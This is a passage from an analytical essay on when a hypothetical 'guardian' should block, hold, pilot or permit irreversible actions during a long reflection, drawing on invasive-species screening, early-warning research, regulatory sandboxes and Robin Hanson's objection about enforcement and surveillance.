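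Lonsdale also suspects that the reported accuracy is too high. Researchers often try a test on a sample with a far higher share of serious weeds than a country would normally receive. The people scoring a plant may already know that it is a weed, and they may drop species they know too little about. Some plants take hundreds of years to become invasive, so a species that counts as harmless today may turn out to be harmful. A guardian would have particular trouble with missing information, since it could not drop the unfamiliar actions that worried it most.

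Scientists who look for signs that an ecosystem is about to collapse can make a related mistake, because they often study past collapses, where they already know the outcome. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that had tipped purely by chance and found that common warning signals gave an elevated rate of false positives. A guardian that designed its test by studying famous disasters could make the same error, so it would also have to check how often the supposed warning signs appeared before actions that ended well.

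False alarms can be very common even when researchers know exactly how a system works. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) compares two ways of detecting an approaching collapse in a simulated system. Set to catch 90 percent of collapses, they had false alarm rates of 49 and 55 percent. If the guardian's test flagged half of all reversible actions, following it would gain 8.1 per action instead of 13.8, which is still better than permitting everything. *Early warning signals* (2013) makes the general point that many false alarms may be acceptable when a missed collapse would do more harm than all of them together.

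Real screening programs seem to pay for themselves despite their mistakes. Importers feared that Australia's plant screening would keep out many harmless and profitable species for every weed it stopped. Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2006), in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, found that the program was worthwhile anyway. It is nearly 90 percent accurate, according to the University of Notre Dame's *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs*. UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows* reports an estimated net benefit of $54,000 to $141,000 per species from screening reptiles and amphibians entering the United States.

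These programs could learn from records of earlier invasions, but a guardian would have no such records for a first launch to another star. Needless blocks also cause harm. Biologists sometimes release an insect or a fungus to control an invasive weed. *Using problem formulation for fit‐for‐purpose pre‐market environmental risk assessments of regulated stressors* reports that many of the agents released decades ago still work safely but would not be approved under today's rules. It warns that leaving an invasive weed alone is also risky, and that people may release agents illegally if approval seems too hard to get.

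### When to pay for an investigation

The value of a test depends on how common irreversible actions are. The table uses the original test and a bad outcome of −1,000, and again shows gains relative to always blocking.

| Share of actions that are irreversible | Chance that a flagged action is irreversible | Gain without the test | Gain with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 17 | 17 | 0 |
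| 2% | 8% | 14 | 15.1 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 19% | 5 | 13.8 | 8.8 |
| 6.7% | 24% | 0 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| 20% | 53% | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 40% | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the guardian should permit even a flagged action, because its chance of being irreversible is still below the threshold. In the bottom row, it should block even a cleared action. The test has no value in either row because no result would change the ruling. It is most valuable when the chance of irreversibility before testing is at the threshold, where the guardian would have no reason to prefer either ruling without the test.

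If each test costs 5, the guardian should permit actions with less than about a 3.5 percent chance of being irreversible, block those with more than a 25 percent chance, and test the rest. The Australian program sorts plants in a similar way. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* describes how officials answer 49 questions about a plant, then accept it if the score is low, reject it if the score is high, and investigate if it falls in between. The paper cites an estimate that the program will save up to 1.8 billion Australian dollars over 50 years.

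The guardian can only block, so it couldn't order anyone to do this research. But it could make clear that it would lift a block once the people behind a project produced good evidence. They would have an incentive to find their own project reversible, so someone without a stake in the result should run the test. Lonsdale similarly asks for weed screening to undergo the blind evaluation that medicine requires.

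### How long a hold should last

The loss from delay has so far been a single figure, but it usually grows with time. Suppose that each year of delay loses c, and that answers arrive at an average rate of λ a year, so the expected wait is 1/λ years. Holding the action for a short time longer costs c for that time. In return, there is some chance that the answer will arrive, and an answer saves p × avoidable loss on average. The hold is worth continuing while

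λ × p × avoidable loss > c

In the running example, the loss of 20 could come from a ten-year wait that loses 2 a year. With a p of 5 percent and an avoidable loss of 300, an answer would prevent a loss of 15 on average. The guardian should therefore hold the action only if it expects an answer within about 7.5 years.

A test result changes this limit considerably.

| What the guardian knows | p | Expected saving from an answer | Longest expected wait worth accepting |
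|---|---|---|---|
| The test cleared the action | 0.7% | 2 | 1 year |
| No test | 5% | 15 | 7.5 years |
| The test flagged the action | 19% | 57 | 29 years |

If the opportunity could disappear, c should also include the yearly chance of that happening multiplied by what the opportunity is worth. This addition shortens every limit in the table.

The rule compares waiting with permitting the action at once, so it applies only while permitting the action is better than never acting. In this example, that is true while p is below about 21 percent. Above that level, the guardian would refuse the action even if it never expected an answer. Holding the action is then no worse than refusing it, apart from the cost of research and enforcement, and people can still permit it if good news arrives.

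So the guardian could hold a dangerous action for thousands of years, as long as it would refuse the action based on what it already knows. Holding a promising action for that long is harder to justify. In the example, the limit is at most 31 years, but it can be much higher if a year's delay loses only a tiny share of the action's value, as MacAskill assumes.

The chance of getting an answer may also fall as time passes. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that researchers can answer the question at all, and that if they can, they will take five years on average. Each year without an answer makes it less likely that they can. After about three and a half years, that chance has fallen to 67 percent, and if p is 5 percent, the guardian should lift the hold then.

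Officials may instead renew a hold merely because the question is still open. *The Long (Self-)Correction* asks how long a proposed pause in AI development would last and what it would be for. A guardian should answer both questions in its orders by naming the uncertainty, the people working on it and a date for review. If nobody is working on the uncertainty, λ is close to zero.

The same essay expresses doubt that people's main problem is a lack of time to think. If that doubt is correct, waiting alone would do little to raise λ. Stocker considers the opposite possibility, that a powerful enough computer could finish the whole moral inquiry in days, which would remove most of the loss from waiting. But as he points out, building the computer could set humanity on a bad path, so the guardian might first have to decide whether to allow it.

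### Bans, holds, pilots and means of reversal

The guardian can do more than permit or block an action. It could allow only a small pilot, or block the action until the people behind it have provided a way to undo it, for example by setting aside money and trained staff to dismantle a project.

The table compares these choices when the bad outcome has a value of −1,000. It assumes that the means of reversal costs 5 and cuts the chance that nobody can undo the action by nine-tenths.

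| Ruling | Value if p is 5% | Value if p is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Permit at once | 47 | −58 |
| Ban permanently | 0 | 0 |
| Hold, when the news will come anyway | 42 | 42 |
| Hold, when only the action can reveal the truth | 27 | 0 |
| Permit a contained pilot of one-tenth, then decide | 42.5 | 32 |
| Permit with a means of reversal | 55.5 | 45 |

Permitting the action with a means of reversal is best in both columns, so a guardian can choose it without knowing whether p is closer to 5 or 40 percent. Requiring a means of reversal is better than permitting the action unconditionally if the requirement costs less than the fall in p multiplied by the avoidable loss. At a p of 5 percent, that limit is 13.5. At 40 percent, holding the action is better than permitting it unconditionally, so the requirement has to be compared with holding and is worthwhile only if it costs less than 8.

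All of this depends on the means of reversal working. If it fails completely, permission is worth −63 when p is 40 percent, which is worse than permitting the action with no safeguard. The applicants should therefore have to show that it works before the action starts, not just submit a written plan. They should also have to keep it working afterward, because staff leave and money runs out.

There may be no such plan to require for a spreading organism. Ecologists disagree about how much to rely on managing invasive species after they arrive. *Weed risk assessment* suggests accepting that prediction is difficult and investing in early detection and management, partly because weeds are quick to survey. Lodge, Simonin and colleagues (2016), in *Risk analysis and bioeconomics of invasive species*, conclude that prevention has the greatest long-term net benefit. Early detection is useful to a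 guardian to the extent that it lowers p. It can lower p for a weed that spreads slowly at first, but not for a probe that nobody could catch.

Financial regulation has an established counterpart to pilots, the "regulatory sandbox". Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the first one in 2016, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). It let companies test new products under supervision, with temporary relief from some rules. The OECD advises regulators to ask whether a sandbox is the least intrusive option, and to use what they learn from it to reform the rules.

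*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) examines how a regulator should set the limits of a sandbox when it doesn't know how a company learns about the dangers of its technology. This matters most when harm comes in rare disasters, because a company that sees none may grow steadily more confident. The best policy in the model is a fixed tax and a hard limit on use, which the regulator can adjust as it becomes more or less optimistic about safety. A guardian can't tax, but it could impose the limit.

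Permanent bans do badly in the table because they give up the chance to use later information. They match a hold only if p is high and nobody can learn without acting. They may still be justified if later decision-makers are likely to misuse the option. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord suggests the milder remedy of delaying people's ability to choose options that would close off many others, or requiring a large supermajority to choose them.

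If an action is above the blocking threshold, the guardian can consider the choices in an order that starts with the least intrusive:

1. Permit the action if the people behind it can show that they could undo it at an acceptable cost.
2. If they can't, and only the action can reveal whether it is safe, permit a pilot that is small enough and well enough contained.
3. If the answer can come from elsewhere, hold the action until a stated date, and renew the hold only if an answer still seems likely soon enough.
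4. If no answer is likely, permit the action if it is worth more than never acting, and otherwise refuse it until something changes.

### Hanson's objection

All of this assumes the guardian can pick out separate actions to rule on. The economist Robin Hanson thinks the changes that matter most don't come in that form. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that many small local choices are correlated, and that within decades they add up to changes so broad and deep that they would be extremely hard to reverse. Because such changes are common, preventing them for centuries would, in his view, take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few exceptional dangers such as nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to a world government.

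A serious objection to a guardian that blocks everything irreversible is that it would have blocked the spread of cities. That spread changed how people work, marry and raise children, and nobody could now restore the old way of life without sacrifices people would refuse to make. Whether counted as one action or millions, it was irreversible by the ordinary definition. A guardian could try to avoid this problem by blocking only what is physically impossible to undo, but then it would block very little except extinction and the launch of objects that nobody could catch up with.

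A guardian that weighs the avoidable loss does better. It permits even an action that is certain to be irreversible when delay would lose more than the information gained by waiting could save. Most changes in fashion, language and taste would pass for that reason. Other changes would pass because waiting would reveal nothing useful. People could have studied city life for centuries in advance without learning much about it, since they had to live in cities to find out.

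The guardian should also count the cost of enforcement. To stop launches to other stars, it might have to watch only a limited number of sites. To stop a change in family life, it would have to watch everyone. If E is the harm done by enforcing a block, the rule becomes

p × avoidable loss > cost of delay + E

If the avoidable loss is 300 and delay loses 20, the guardian should permit even a change that is certain to be irreversible when stopping it would do more than 280 of harm. Under this rule, the guardian would mostly leave ordinary social life alone and concentrate on a few large actions that it could stop without doing too much harm. Hanson himself accepts that the world might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, to give people longer to think about especially important decisions.

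The rule works less well when harm comes from many small choices. Suppose 1,000 people each want to do something that yields an immediate 0.02, and each person who goes ahead adds an equal share of the harm. The comparison is then the same for one person as for all 1,000, and the threshold is still 6.7 percent. Above that, the guardian has to stop everyone, which is the universal control that Hanson fears.

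If the harm instead appears only once more than half of them have gone ahead, a guardian that considers each request separately can miss it. When everyone else is going ahead, stopping one person makes no difference, so the avoidable loss from each person's choice is zero. The guardian would therefore approve every request, and the harm would follow. To prevent it, the guardian would have to limit how many people go ahead and police everyone who might push the number over that limit.

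Counting enforcement can also mean accepting a serious loss. If a gradual change in people's values threatens the reflection, and only constant surveillance could prevent that change, the rule may require the guardian to allow it. Given the figures, that would be the right ruling, but the reflection would not have the protection its supporters want. They might reply that people can go on reflecting while society changes, as they always have. This is reasonable if people remain free to disagree and correct mistakes, but much less so if one group is gradually gaining the power to stop them.

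Enforcing even a short list of blocked actions could have serious downsides. Stocker argues that some people would gain by breaking a long reflection early, and would be more tempted to do so if they expected someone else to break it. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could hold them back. He also doubts that 500 generations would give up their own interests for people in the far future. The guardian would need to include the danger from authoritarian institutions in E before deciding that a narrow block had few downsides.

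Hanson also worries that the guardian would never step down. People would get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Making each hold lapse unless a majority renews it would remove that veto, though a good hold might expire through neglect. This rule wouldn't help if most people had grown up under the hold and wanted to keep it.
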